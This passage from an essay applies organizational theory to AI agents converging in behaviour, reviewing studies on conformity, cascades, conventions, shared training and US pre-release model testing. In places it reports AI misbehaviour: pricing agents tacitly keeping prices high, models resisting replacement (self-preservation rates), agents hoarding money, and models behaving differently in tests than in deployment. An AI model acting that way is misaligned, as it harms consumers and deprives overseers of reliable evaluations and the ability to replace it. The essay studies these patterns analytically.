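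The title's claim about better models depends on combining these two results. Each simulated market contained copies of a single model, so the results don't reflect correlation between different models. All three models were small or mid-sized. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so some of the error may have come from following instructions. The simulation provides stronger evidence that shared bad information is dangerous than that greater capability increases the danger.

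### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also become alike by all charging high prices. Suppose two shops buy the same item for $6 each and sell it to a shared pool of 100 customers a day. Customers buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match. At $10, each shop earns $200 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it earns $300 that day. If the other matches the cut the next day, each then earns $150 a day. By the fourth day, the shop that cut its price first has earned less in total than if it had kept its price at $10. Two sellers can therefore keep prices high without an agreement, as long as each expects the other to match a price cut.

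Ezaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) in which pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Fish and colleagues also found that small changes in the wording of the instructions could affect how high prices went.

This could be adaptation, since high prices benefit every seller. But agents that share training may also predict one another more easily and so avoid a price war. Pairing each agent with one from a different developer would help separate these explanations.

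High prices alone don't show that sellers are keeping them high. In the freight market, the average price nearly doubled even though the carriers followed a fixed rule, because the shippers crowded onto the same carriers.

Agents may have more trouble adapting when they are rewarded for being different. Ezaki and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues in which language models played coordination games. When the payoffs rewarded divergence, the models stayed about as similar as before, whereas people differentiated.

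The freight agents did spread out, especially when they could see the remaining capacity. That figure changed as loads went out during the day, so agents choosing at different moments saw different information. Similar agents with the same information may have no way to work out which of them should choose something else.

### When operators replace their agents

Selection among AI agents mostly happens when operators keep a model, copy it to more tasks or replace it. Many of the obstacles to change that Hannan and Freeman described are weaker for AI agents, because a model has no buildings to sell and no departments to resist it. Some remain, since a company may have built its tools and tests around the old model. Hannan and Freeman also noted that selection at one level can be adaptation at a higher one, as when a company adapts by replacing its model, even though neither model has changed.

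Operators switching models could make a market's agents alike quickly. Suppose ten models each run a tenth of the agents. Every three months, a fifth of the operators using the other nine models switch to the one with the best test results, which is the same model each time. After two years, that model runs about 85% of the agents. The chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same model has risen from 10% to 72%, even though no model's behavior has changed.

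Ross and colleagues point out that each operator has a reason to choose the most capable model, even if the market as a whole would work better with more variety. If they are right that capable models behave more alike, the few models that remain in use would also be more similar.

The choice of model can also affect the whole market. When the freight agents could choose from all 20 carriers, those using Gemini concentrated most heavily on a few carriers, while those using Claude stayed fairly dispersed. A company that picks a model because it is cheap may affect how crowded its market becomes.

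Neither simulation allowed operators to replace a model, so neither measured how strong this selection is. Which models it favors would depend on what operators reward. A cheap model that never resists replacement could stay in use for years. But if operators judged trading agents only by their final balance, they might keep the ones that hoard money, whatever the agents' original purpose.

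## Pressure from funders, regulators and operators

An operator that dislikes what its agent does can replace the agent or change its instructions. If many operators give the same instruction, their agents may all start to act the same way. Funders and regulators have a similar power over organizations. A government that pays for most of a hospital's patients can insist on a particular accounting system, and the hospital will probably install it if it can't get the money elsewhere.

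Such dependence gives organizations a reason to seek autonomy, but many never get it. DiMaggio and Powell called the resulting kind of similarity coercive.

### Who depends on whom

Their 1983 paper contains four hypotheses about dependence:

- The more an organization depends on another, the more it will come to resemble that organization.
- The more an organization's resources come from one place, the more it will come to resemble whoever supplies them.
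- The more a field relies on a single source of support, or on several similar ones, the more alike its organizations will be.
- The more the organizations in a field deal with agencies of the state, the more alike they will be.

Twenty charities that depend heavily on the same funder should grow alike, but they might not if each had a different funder, just as agencies might not if they yield to different authorities. The state makes organizations more alike partly because government bodies tend to apply the same formal rules to everyone they deal with.

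The predictions that organizations will come to resemble their funders seem weaker. A health ministry with no triage nurses of its own may require every clinic it funds to have one. The clinics then become more like one another, but hardly more like the ministry.

### Civil service reform in American cities

The classic test compares American cities whose states required them to adopt a civil service with cities whose states let them choose. In the late nineteenth century, politicians commonly gave city jobs to their supporters. Reformers wanted cities to hire by examination and give employees some protection from dismissal.

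Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied how civil service reform spread among American cities from 1880 to 1935. It spread rapidly where the state required it and gradually elsewhere. Where states did not require it, a city's characteristics predicted early adoption but not later adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities adopted the reform to solve practical problems, while later ones adopted it because people had come to expect it of a proper city.

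This is good evidence that a mandate can make organizations adopt the same structure quickly, although states that passed mandates may have had cities that were readier for reform. The conclusion about later adopters is less secure, because a failure to predict adoption doesn't show that legitimacy caused it. *Civil Service Adoption in America* identifies another cause, the political influence of city employees, which earlier research had largely neglected. Kennedy and Fiss later challenged the two-stage model with a study in which both early and late adopters expected gains in efficiency and legitimacy, according to *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017).

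The federal government later made a similar requirement a condition of funding. A 1939 amendment to the Social Security Act required state and local governments to use merit-based hiring for staff who administered social security, health or unemployment funds. Cities rarely abolished their civil service once they had one, so organizations that become alike because of a mandate may stay alike after it ends.

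A city could still pass a civil service law and go on hiring the mayor's friends.

### Adoption on paper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why such gaps between rules and practice might be common. People have firm ideas about what a proper organization contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, and seldom check whether these improve the work. An organization with the expected parts gains legitimacy, which helps it get loans, donations and official approval. One example is economic forecasts, which may make a plan more credible to investors even if nobody in the organization reads or believes them. If the plan fails, the managers can use the forecasts to show that they acted prudently.

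However, the parts an organization is expected to have can get in the way of its work. A government curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular school, and two required programmes may both have authority over the same decision. An organization would expose these conflicts by enforcing every rule, but it would lose support if it openly rejected the rules.

Organizations can escape these pressures through decoupling, which lets staff do the work as they think best. Managers leave decisions to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan observe that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates.

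Decoupled organizations also have reason to avoid inspection, and outsiders often help them do so. Accrediting bodies and boards may accept credentials at face value because looking closely would unsettle everyone. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organizations in the same industry to look alike on paper while varying a good deal in practice. They thought this less likely where customers can easily judge the product. Their article is theoretical, so evidence for it had to come later.

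Many American companies adopted long-term pay plans for their chief executives. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that late adopters were less likely than early ones to put their plans into effect. The late adopters appear to have been responding more to outside expectations than to their own needs. Counting only announced plans would therefore overstate how much alike the companies were becoming.

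Studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review suggest that organizations are more likely to decouple, or adopt a practice formally without changing how they work, under strong coercive pressure, and even more so if they distrust whoever applies it. They decouple less when the people they depend on care about the practice and can monitor it. A mandate without checks may therefore produce quick adoption but little change in the work.

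Even real compliance doesn't guarantee convergence. If a ministry asks two councils to publish more performance reports, one might go from two a year to five and the other from six to nine. Both would have complied, but the gap between them would be the same. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found something like this among British public organizations. They found a high degree of similarity when they measured compliance with the pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice.

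### Who can set rules for AI agents

An AI agent depends on the developer of its model, the operator who instructs it, and often the owners of websites or software it needs to access. Each can impose rules on a different group of agents.

| Who or what sets the terms | What the terms usually govern | What they could make alike |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Limits on conduct, and whose instructions come first | Agents built on that developer's models, whatever their task |
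| Operator | The task, the tools, spending limits and when to ask a person | One operator's agents, whichever models they use |
| Platform | Identification, the rate of requests and forbidden uses | Agents from any developer that use the platform |
| Technical protocol | The format of messages between agents and tools | The form of a request, but not the choice of what to request |
| Government testing | Access to a model before release | Developers' release procedures, and agents' conduct only if release depends on it |

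OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are published rules for the companies' models. Both generally rank the developer's rules above an operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions above a user's. No regulator imposed this ranking, so the agreement between the two companies isn't evidence of coercion. Within one company's products, though, the same rules apply to agents with very different tasks. Developers implement the rules largely through training, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the effect of shared training.

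Operators' instructions can make agents behave differently even when they run on the same model. One shop may tell its agent to approve any refund under $50, while another tells its agent to approve none. A shared protocol has less effect on whether agents act alike. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives models a common way to find and call outside tools, but two agents that use it may send requests in the same format and still make opposite decisions.

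A rule that requires an action should produce much more similarity than one that forbids an action. If two agents each choose at random among five actions, they agree 20% of the time. If both obey the rule, forbidding one action raises that to 25%, while requiring one raises it to 100%. Many limits on AI conduct are prohibitions, which may prevent a lot of harm while leaving agents free to differ in nearly everything else.

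No study seems to have measured how far common rules of conduct raise the agreement rate among agents, though a few earlier results offer indirect evidence. In Migliarini and colleagues' tests, the instruction to accept replacement narrowed the gap in self-preservation rates between two versions of one model from about 43 percentage points to 29. But the standard version's rate went from roughly twice the other's to ten times it, so whether the versions became more alike depends on the measure. The ten models in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment still behaved differently under the same prohibitions.

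A direct study could give agents from several developers the same tasks with and without a common rule. It would need to measure similarity separately for the behavior the rule covers and for all other behavior. Otherwise, a rule about logging purchases might seem to have made the agents more alike in general when it had only made them log purchases in the same way.

### Testing before release in the United States

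Government testing of AI models became much more contentious in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank wary of federal control over AI releases.

On June 2, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order with a broader scheme. It directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can:

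- ask the government whether a model is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argued soon afterwards that the administration could not have lawfully created such a requirement without a statute.

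On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the entire public lost access. An essay for the Harvard Law Review suggests that export rules fit AI models awkwardly. In May 2025, the department had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its control list.

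Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The center is a progressive think tank and a strong critic of the administration, but others make similar points. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June 12 action an arbitrary form of licensing, imposed after release and without agreed thresholds. Lawyers could see why developers might feel obliged to join even before that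 action had time to affect other companies. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* cites the risk of national security scrutiny and the reputational damage from staying out.

The order didn't create a legal licensing requirement, but OpenAI appears to have waited for permission in at least this case. This counts as coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, which doesn't require a formal mandate. It is weaker evidence that every developer will behave the same way, particularly if officials decide case by case.

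The published order makes demands on developers, not on deployed agents. Companies might submit models on the same schedule, deal with the same officials and select partners in the same way while their agents still behaved quite differently. Agents could become more alike if the government cleared a model only after its developer had trained it to refuse certain hacking tasks. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether or how often this happens.

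The government may also test something different from what people later use. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that further training can change a model's abilities without much computing power, so a rule triggered by computing power alone would miss such changes. The American order relies on a test of abilities instead. But an operator can still add tools and instructions after the test, so the same model may end up in agents that act very differently.

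### Behaviour under inspection

An organization that has decoupled its structure from its work would prefer that inspectors look at the structure rather than the work. AI evaluators seem to face a similar problem. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models can behave differently in testing and in use. If so, agents from several developers could all pass the same safety test and then behave less alike, or less safely, in use than they did in the test.

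The parallel is a useful warning against treating test results as a record of ordinary conduct, but it fails in other respects. Organizations decouple deliberately, and doing so often gives staff room to do work that the formal rules would obstruct. A model may behave differently in a test because the test is unlike the situations it meets in use, without any attempt to deceive. A model also has no division between managers who write the policy and staff who ignore it.

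The organizations Meyer and Rowan describe survive partly because outsiders politely avoid inspecting them, whereas AI evaluators try to inspect models. Evaluators can also repeat a task on copies of one model, changing only the signs that it is a test.

There is also no reason to expect decoupled agents to differ from one another in practice, as decoupled organizations do. A hundred agents built on one model might share the same habit of behaving better in tests than in use. They would then be alike in both settings, and a test they could recognize as a test would give the wrong result for all of them.

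## Imitation under uncertainty

Organizations also copy one another when no funder or regulator requires it. A small charity may not know which accounting system is best, but it can see which ones other charities use. If those charities knew something about the options when they chose, copying them may be more sensible than guessing.

### When following others makes sense

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how sensible copying can lead a whole group to the wrong choice. In an *informational cascade*, people who have watched others choose do best to make the same choice, whatever their own information suggests.

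Suppose charities take turns choosing between two accounting systems. One system is better, and initially each is equally likely to be the better one. Every charity runs a private trial, which identifies the better system 70% of the time. It can see what earlier charities chose, but not the results of their trials. When its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

1. The first charity has only its own trial to go on, so it chooses the system that did better in the trial.
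2. The second charity can work out the first one's trial result from its choice. If its own result agrees, it chooses the same system. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two charities chose differently, their trials must have disagreed. Those results cancel out, so the third charity is in the same position as the first.
4. If the first two chose the same system, the third should choose it too, even if its own trial disagrees. Its own result cancels out the first charity's, which leaves the second charity's choice. That choice may have come from a coin toss, but it is still some evidence for the system.
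5. The third charity would have made this choice whatever its trial showed, so the fourth learns nothing from it and should also follow the first two. The same is true of every later charity.

| Choices of the first two charities | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the better system | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 0.595 |
| Both choose the worse system | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.195 |
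| They choose differently | 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 | 0.210 |

If the first two choose differently, the next two face the same odds, and so on until a pair agrees. The chance that the cascade settles on the worse system is therefore:

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{0.195}{0.195+0.595}\approx 0.247$$

About one cascade in four is wrong. A charity that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps a little. But if eleven charities shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. If the trials were less accurate, right only 60% of the time, about 37% of cascades would be wrong.

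A long cascade rests on no more evidence than a short one. If the hundredth charity's own trial disagrees with the crowd, the charity should be only about 57% confident that the crowd is right, the same as the third charity would be. If someone then published one more trial of the same quality that also went against the crowd, the charity should follow its own result. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly.

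They also used cascades to explain why conformity is often local. If charities in each of two cities couldn't see the choices made in the other, the two cities would settle on different systems more than a third of the time, even with the same needs and equally good trials.

### What organizations copy

Real organizations can often see more than a list of choices. Haunschild (1996), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, a working paper that became an article with Anne Miner, distinguished three kinds of copying:

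- *frequency imitation*: doing what many others do;
- *trait imitation*: doing what organizations with certain features do, such as large or successful ones;
- *outcome imitation*: doing what seems to have worked for others.

Haunschild and Miner tested these three kinds of copying by studying which investment bank the buyer hired as its adviser in 539 acquisitions from 1988 to 1993. They measured outcomes by the premium that a bank's earlier clients had paid for the companies they bought. All three kinds of copying occurred independently of one another, but buyers learned from outcomes only when the outcomes were very noticeable.

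Uncertainty clearly strengthened frequency imitation and had mixed effects on the other two kinds. According to Stanford University's account of the research, companies learned less from others' outcomes when it was hard to value the target or judge the banker's skill. This may be reasonable, because a high premium is weak evidence of how well a bank did its work if nobody knows what the target was worth. But learning from outcomes could also correct a bad cascade. If buyers ignore outcomes when they are least sure of themselves, a popular but mediocre bank could stay popular for a long time.

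In 1983, DiMaggio and Powell had made the slightly different prediction that an organization would model itself more on others it considers successful when it is unsure how to achieve its goals. They expected the same when the goals themselves are ambiguous, partly because copying another organization is easier than arguing openly about goals, which can be painful. They also predicted that organizations in a field would become alike faster when they had fewer visible models to choose from.

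The bank study supports the proposed link between uncertainty and copying, but the effect was clearest for copying common choices, not successful organizations. Leiter, however, found little sign that uncertainty made Australian nonprofits more alike, and Kraatz and Zajac found that liberal arts colleges generally didn't copy the most prestigious colleges.

### Borrowed rules in online communities

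It is usually hard to find out why an organization adopted a rule decades ago, but the people who wrote an online community's rules are often still around. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders from 34 communities in 2022, including discussion forums on Reddit, fan encyclopedias on Fandom, and servers on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. The researchers looked for communities with similar rules, so the interviews can explain the similarity but not show how common it is.

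Few leaders had rules in mind when their community began. Most looked for a template elsewhere, and some said they lacked the experience to write rules themselves. One leader, a lawyer, compared this to reading other contracts before drafting a new one. Existing rules showed which problems other communities had run into, so copying them gave newcomers information they lacked. People in the cascade model copy for a similar reason.

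Some Fediverse leaders copied a whole set of rules and never changed it. A common source was mastodon.social, a large early server created by the developer of the network's most widely used software. One leader said its rules made sense and that many other servers already referred to them. Copying such a server's rules partly because many others refer to them combines trait imitation with frequency imitation.

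Leaders of Fediverse servers also hoped that copying familiar rules would show that they moderated properly, because the people who run other servers could block theirs. Some of the similarity therefore came from outside pressure, even though no authority had imposed the rules. Leaders on Reddit and Fandom didn't mention copying purely to look legitimate.

Many communities also changed the rules they had borrowed. One Reddit leader ran two question-and-answer forums and kept the rules strict in one and loose in the other so that each would offer something different. Like the liberal arts colleges, communities that overlap have a reason to differ, which limits how alike copying makes them.

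### AI agents that can see a majority

Researchers can control exactly what each AI agent sees before it chooses. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. Each group began evenly split. At each step, one agent chosen at random saw a list of all the others' current choices and then stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and nobody told them to agree or rewarded them for agreeing.

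The researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In the preprint, one formula fitted all of them well except GPT-3.5 Turbo:

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m)+1]$$

Here $P(m)$ is the chance that an agent chooses the first option, and $m$ is the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second. The *majority force*, $\beta$, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 60% of the others hold the first option, $m$ is 0.2.

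| Majority force | Chance of choosing the first option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |

A small lead tends to disappear when the majority force is below 1 and grow when it is above 1, although even then a few agents may keep holding out. The force must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size for the group to reach complete agreement quickly. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the force also weakens as the group grows, so there is a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely.

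De Marzo and colleagues estimated that limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. The preprint's test of how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree was run only once, and all ten models date from 2023 or 2024. But the more capable models generally followed the majority more strongly, which suggests that newer ones might too.

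News reports in August 2026 accurately described this as agents agreeing without anyone telling them to, but the choice was unusual. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the experiment had no correct answer and no practical consequence. An agent had nothing to learn from the others, so this wasn't a cascade in Bikhchandani and colleagues' sense. The list of others' choices was almost the only information in the instructions, which may be why the models relied on it so heavily. The instructions also called the other agents friends, though the results stayed broadly the same when the researchers varied the wording.

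A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), used meaningful options, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. With these options, agents had leanings of their own, so the new formula replaces $m$ with $m+h$, where $h$ is the strength of the leaning. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always returned to renewable energy, even when nearly all of them started with fossil fuels. On a question about gender and biological sex, groups that started evenly split always moved to the same side, but groups that started with 90% on the other side nearly always stayed there.

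For Gemma, more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions were of this second kind, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. In these pairs, a large enough majority can hold a group to an opinion that its agents would not reach from an even start. The researchers call this misalignment, whether or not people would approve of the opinion.

### Seeing only a few others

Outside an experiment, few agents would see what every other agent has chosen. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 agents in simulated social networks. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it.

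The number of contacts mattered as well as the percentage. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A researcher who measured only the response to percentages would wrongly predict how far posts spread.

Content mattered most when agents had few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it 82% of the time. For the other three posts, the figure was at most 23%. In the sparsest network, the gun post could spread from under 2% of agents to about 73%. The other posts' final spread increased only gradually with the number of agents who shared them at the start.

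All the agents used the same small model and were told to maximize engagement. Sharing whatever was already popular may have been a reasonable way to do that, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would copy as readily on a different task.

### Conventions and rewards for matching

Copying is useful when the aim is to match someone else, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, randomly paired agents from a group of 24 and asked each to pick one of ten letters. Both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five encounters, and the instructions didn't mention a wider group.

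With all four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter. Three of the models took no more than 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. In a simpler version with two letters, an agent that had matched its first partner used the same letter again 99% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched letters 97% of the time. Simple responses like these, repeated across many pairs, were enough to produce a convention nobody had planned.

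Some of this agreement came from preferences the agents had before they interacted. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. Ashery and colleagues also found groups that favoured particular letters even though their agents showed no detectable preference at the start.

Critics objected that a model may have read about such games in training and be repeating the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) addresses this objection. Knowing the game could explain why agents expect a convention to form, but it less naturally explains why different models favoured different letters.

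In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how group size changes the result, mostly by simulating agents from the response probabilities of real models. Larger groups settled on one word more predictably. Single Qwen, Phi, GPT and Llama agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT or Llama agents settled on "his". Interaction made agents within each group more alike, but it could make groups built on different models less alike.

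### When agents exchange reasons

In the cascade model, mistakes persist because followers can't see the evidence behind earlier choices, so agents that explain their choices might do better. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents, which exchanged messages for eight rounds. Each message gave the agent's position and one reason for it. The questions were either maths problems with two possible answers or political statements to accept or reject. The researchers also told agents which of their contacts were friendly and which were not.

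Agreement grew over the rounds, but not always around the view that was ahead at the start. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, an initial majority weakened or lost its lead in up to 11–12% of communities. On the maths problems, communities of all four main models switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. In the model that El and colleagues fitted to the results, agents with the correct answer had more influence on their neighbours.

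That is what we would expect if agents can tell good reasons from bad ones. It might also have happened because each round gave the agents another attempt at the problem, and El and colleagues note that language models often do better with more computation. On the political statements, which had no correct answer, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. El and colleagues suggest that discussion may amplify biases the agents inherit from their underlying models.

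Chance also played a large part. When the researchers reran a community with the same agents, contacts and question, it often developed differently. Two groups of agents could therefore start with the same views and end up with different ones.

### Convergence that conformity doesn't explain

Agents in a conversation can also become repetitive without copying one another. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. They did this three times with each of five models. To measure how far a conversation had moved from where it began, they converted the text of every ten rounds into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

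The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their conversations soon stopped changing much. On a scale where 0 means no change, the last 500 rounds differed from the first ten by an average of only 0.19. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. Kong and colleagues call this pattern *semantic collapse* and tried thirteen kinds of intervention to prevent it.

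| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Much more random word choice | One model's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its range of meaning shrank |
| Models from different families in one conversation | No reliable increase in range |
| Adjusting a model internally to make it less agreeable | Compliance fell by 58%, with no increase in range |
| Versions of models with weaker safety training | No reliable increase in range |
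| Training a model to be more varied | Conversations differed more from one another, but mainly because each repeated different nonsense |

If the agents had converged because they were eager to agree, making one less agreeable should have helped, but it didn't. More tellingly, the same levelling-off occurred when Kong and colleagues left a single model to continue from its own earlier text, with no other agent to conform to. They suggest that models tend to repeat patterns that already dominate the text in front of them, whoever wrote it.

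Conformity may still have contributed, since the tests show only that it wasn't the whole cause. Most conditions had just three runs per model, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit from some of the changes. The main measures also tracked the conversation as a whole, not how much each agent came to resemble the others.

The models didn't all come to write alike either. A program trained to recognize each model's writing could still do so late in the conversations. Two moved towards collectivist language and two towards individualist.

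### What deployed agents can see

Outside the laboratory, an agent can copy others only if it can see some of what they do. Operators often design teams of agents to allow this. El and colleagues compare their simulations to existing systems in which every agent reads all the others' previous answers before revising its own, or in which agents debate and criticize one another's solutions. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, can also read one another's posts.

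Agents that work for different companies usually see little of each other's choices. A travel-booking agent doesn't normally learn which flights other agents have booked, and a coding agent can't read another company's private code. But agents may see traces of other agents' choices in prices, reviews, published software and bestseller lists. If agents treat a high place on a bestseller list as evidence of quality, each purchase makes the next one more likely, so they could start a cascade without exchanging messages.

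There seems to be no good estimate of how often deployed agents can see what other agents do. Protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent make it easier for agents from different developers to communicate, but their existence doesn't show how many agents use them, or for what. Flint and colleagues cite a forecast that the market for multi-agent systems will grow from $5.4 billion in 2024 to $236 billion by 2034, but much of that spending could go to teams of agents that work for a single operator and never see anyone else's agents.

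Operators worried about copying could have each agent decide before it sees what the others chose. If the first eleven charities in the accounting example had chosen without seeing one another's decisions, the twelfth could have used all eleven trial results as well as its own, which would have cut its chance of error from nearly 25% to about 8%. This improvement depends on the trials' errors being independent, which is doubtful for eleven agents built on the same model.

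## Shared training: professions in organizations, data and base models in AI

The charities' accounting trials would also be less independent if the people who ran them had all taken the same course. Shared training can lead people to the same answer even if they never meet and nobody pressures them to agree.

### Managers from the same schools

DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organizations would become more alike the more they chose managers by academic credentials and the more those managers took part in professional associations. Employers that recruit from the same few schools hire similar people, who plan and budget in similar ways.

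In *The Rationalization of Charity*, Hwang and Powell (2009) studied how managers' backgrounds were related to the use of four practices: strategic planning, independent financial audits, numerical evaluation of programmes and the hiring of consultants. They used 2003–2004 data from a random sample of charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Charities with paid staff and full-time managers used these practices more. Executives from the management professions actively promoted them, and executives from "semi-professions", a term that usually covers work such as teaching and nursing, did so to a lesser extent. Executives who were doctors, lawyers or clergy favoured them no more than those without professional credentials.

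The effect of shared training on organizations depends on what the profession teaches. In *Breaking Good?*, Meyer (2025) notes that professional standards in fields such as medicine and social work may conflict with business-like practices. Those standards could make hospitals more like one another while keeping them different from banks.

Hwang and Powell's comparison can't show how much the managers caused the practices. A charity that already wanted plans and audits may have hired someone who knew how to produce them, or a funder may have required the plans and audits. *Managing Through Challenges* (Gammal, Simard and colleagues, 2005), a report from the same project, found that 46% of the area's charities developed a strategic or business plan, compared with more than 60% of those with government or foundation money. Management training is also far from universal. According to *Street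 Credentials and Management Backgrounds*, many nonprofit leaders rise through experience in their field alone.

The plans do seem to have affected what charities did. Meyer describes a study by Horvath and colleagues of 200 Bay Area nonprofits. Those with a strategic plan in 2005 were less likely to become insolvent over the next decade, but also responded less to their communities' needs.

Companies provide better evidence that education itself changes conduct. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, 2025) followed American and Danish companies that appointed a chief executive with a business degree. Within five years, wages had fallen by 6% in the United States and 3% in Denmark, relative to companies whose chief executives had no such degree. The companies did not grow faster afterwards. Companies already planning to cut wages might have chosen such executives for that reason,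 so the researchers also looked at appointments that followed a manager's retirement or death.

People who are less inclined to share profits with workers might also be more likely to study business. Acemoglu and colleagues accounted for this in the 2022 version of the paper by using role models' influence on Danish students' choice of degree. They concluded that the effect came from what the students learned, not from who chose to study business.

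But wages can fall without companies becoming more similar. If only some companies change, they may grow less alike, as with the liberal arts colleges.

### How AI models come to share a formation

Two agents that run on the same model have had identical training, and models from different developers can share much of theirs. Developers collect text largely from the same public internet. They may also tune their models towards the same kinds of answers. In *preference tuning*, a person or another model judges which of two answers to a request is better, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better kind more likely. If raters everywhere like polite, cautious answers, models from rival companies will tend to produce them. A developer can also train a model on answers that another model wrote, which is called *distillation*. The new model may pick up the older one's mistakes along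 with its skills, and outsiders may never learn that the two are connected.

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) argues from such overlaps that agents shopping on people's behalf may choose a narrower range of products than people do. It is a position paper with no new data, but it cites early evidence that agents concentrate on a few products and that updating a model can shift market shares substantially.

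When a developer updates a model, every agent that uses the new version may change its behavior on the same day. Professions have no close equivalent. A new business school curriculum takes decades to reach most managers, because graduates start work in different years and go on to learn different things.

### Wrong answers in common

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

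| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Actual average agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Extra agreement if the developer is the same | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if the base architecture is the same | 7.6 points | No data |
| Extra agreement if both models are more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

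The last row adds up the effects that Kim and colleagues report for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, higher accuracy was associated with far more agreement between models than a shared developer was. A buyer who switches to a rival company's equally good model may therefore get less variety than expected.

But the link between accuracy and shared errors may come partly from the questions. The ones that accurate models still miss may have an especially tempting wrong answer. Some official answers in widely used question sets are also wrong, so two models that both found the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

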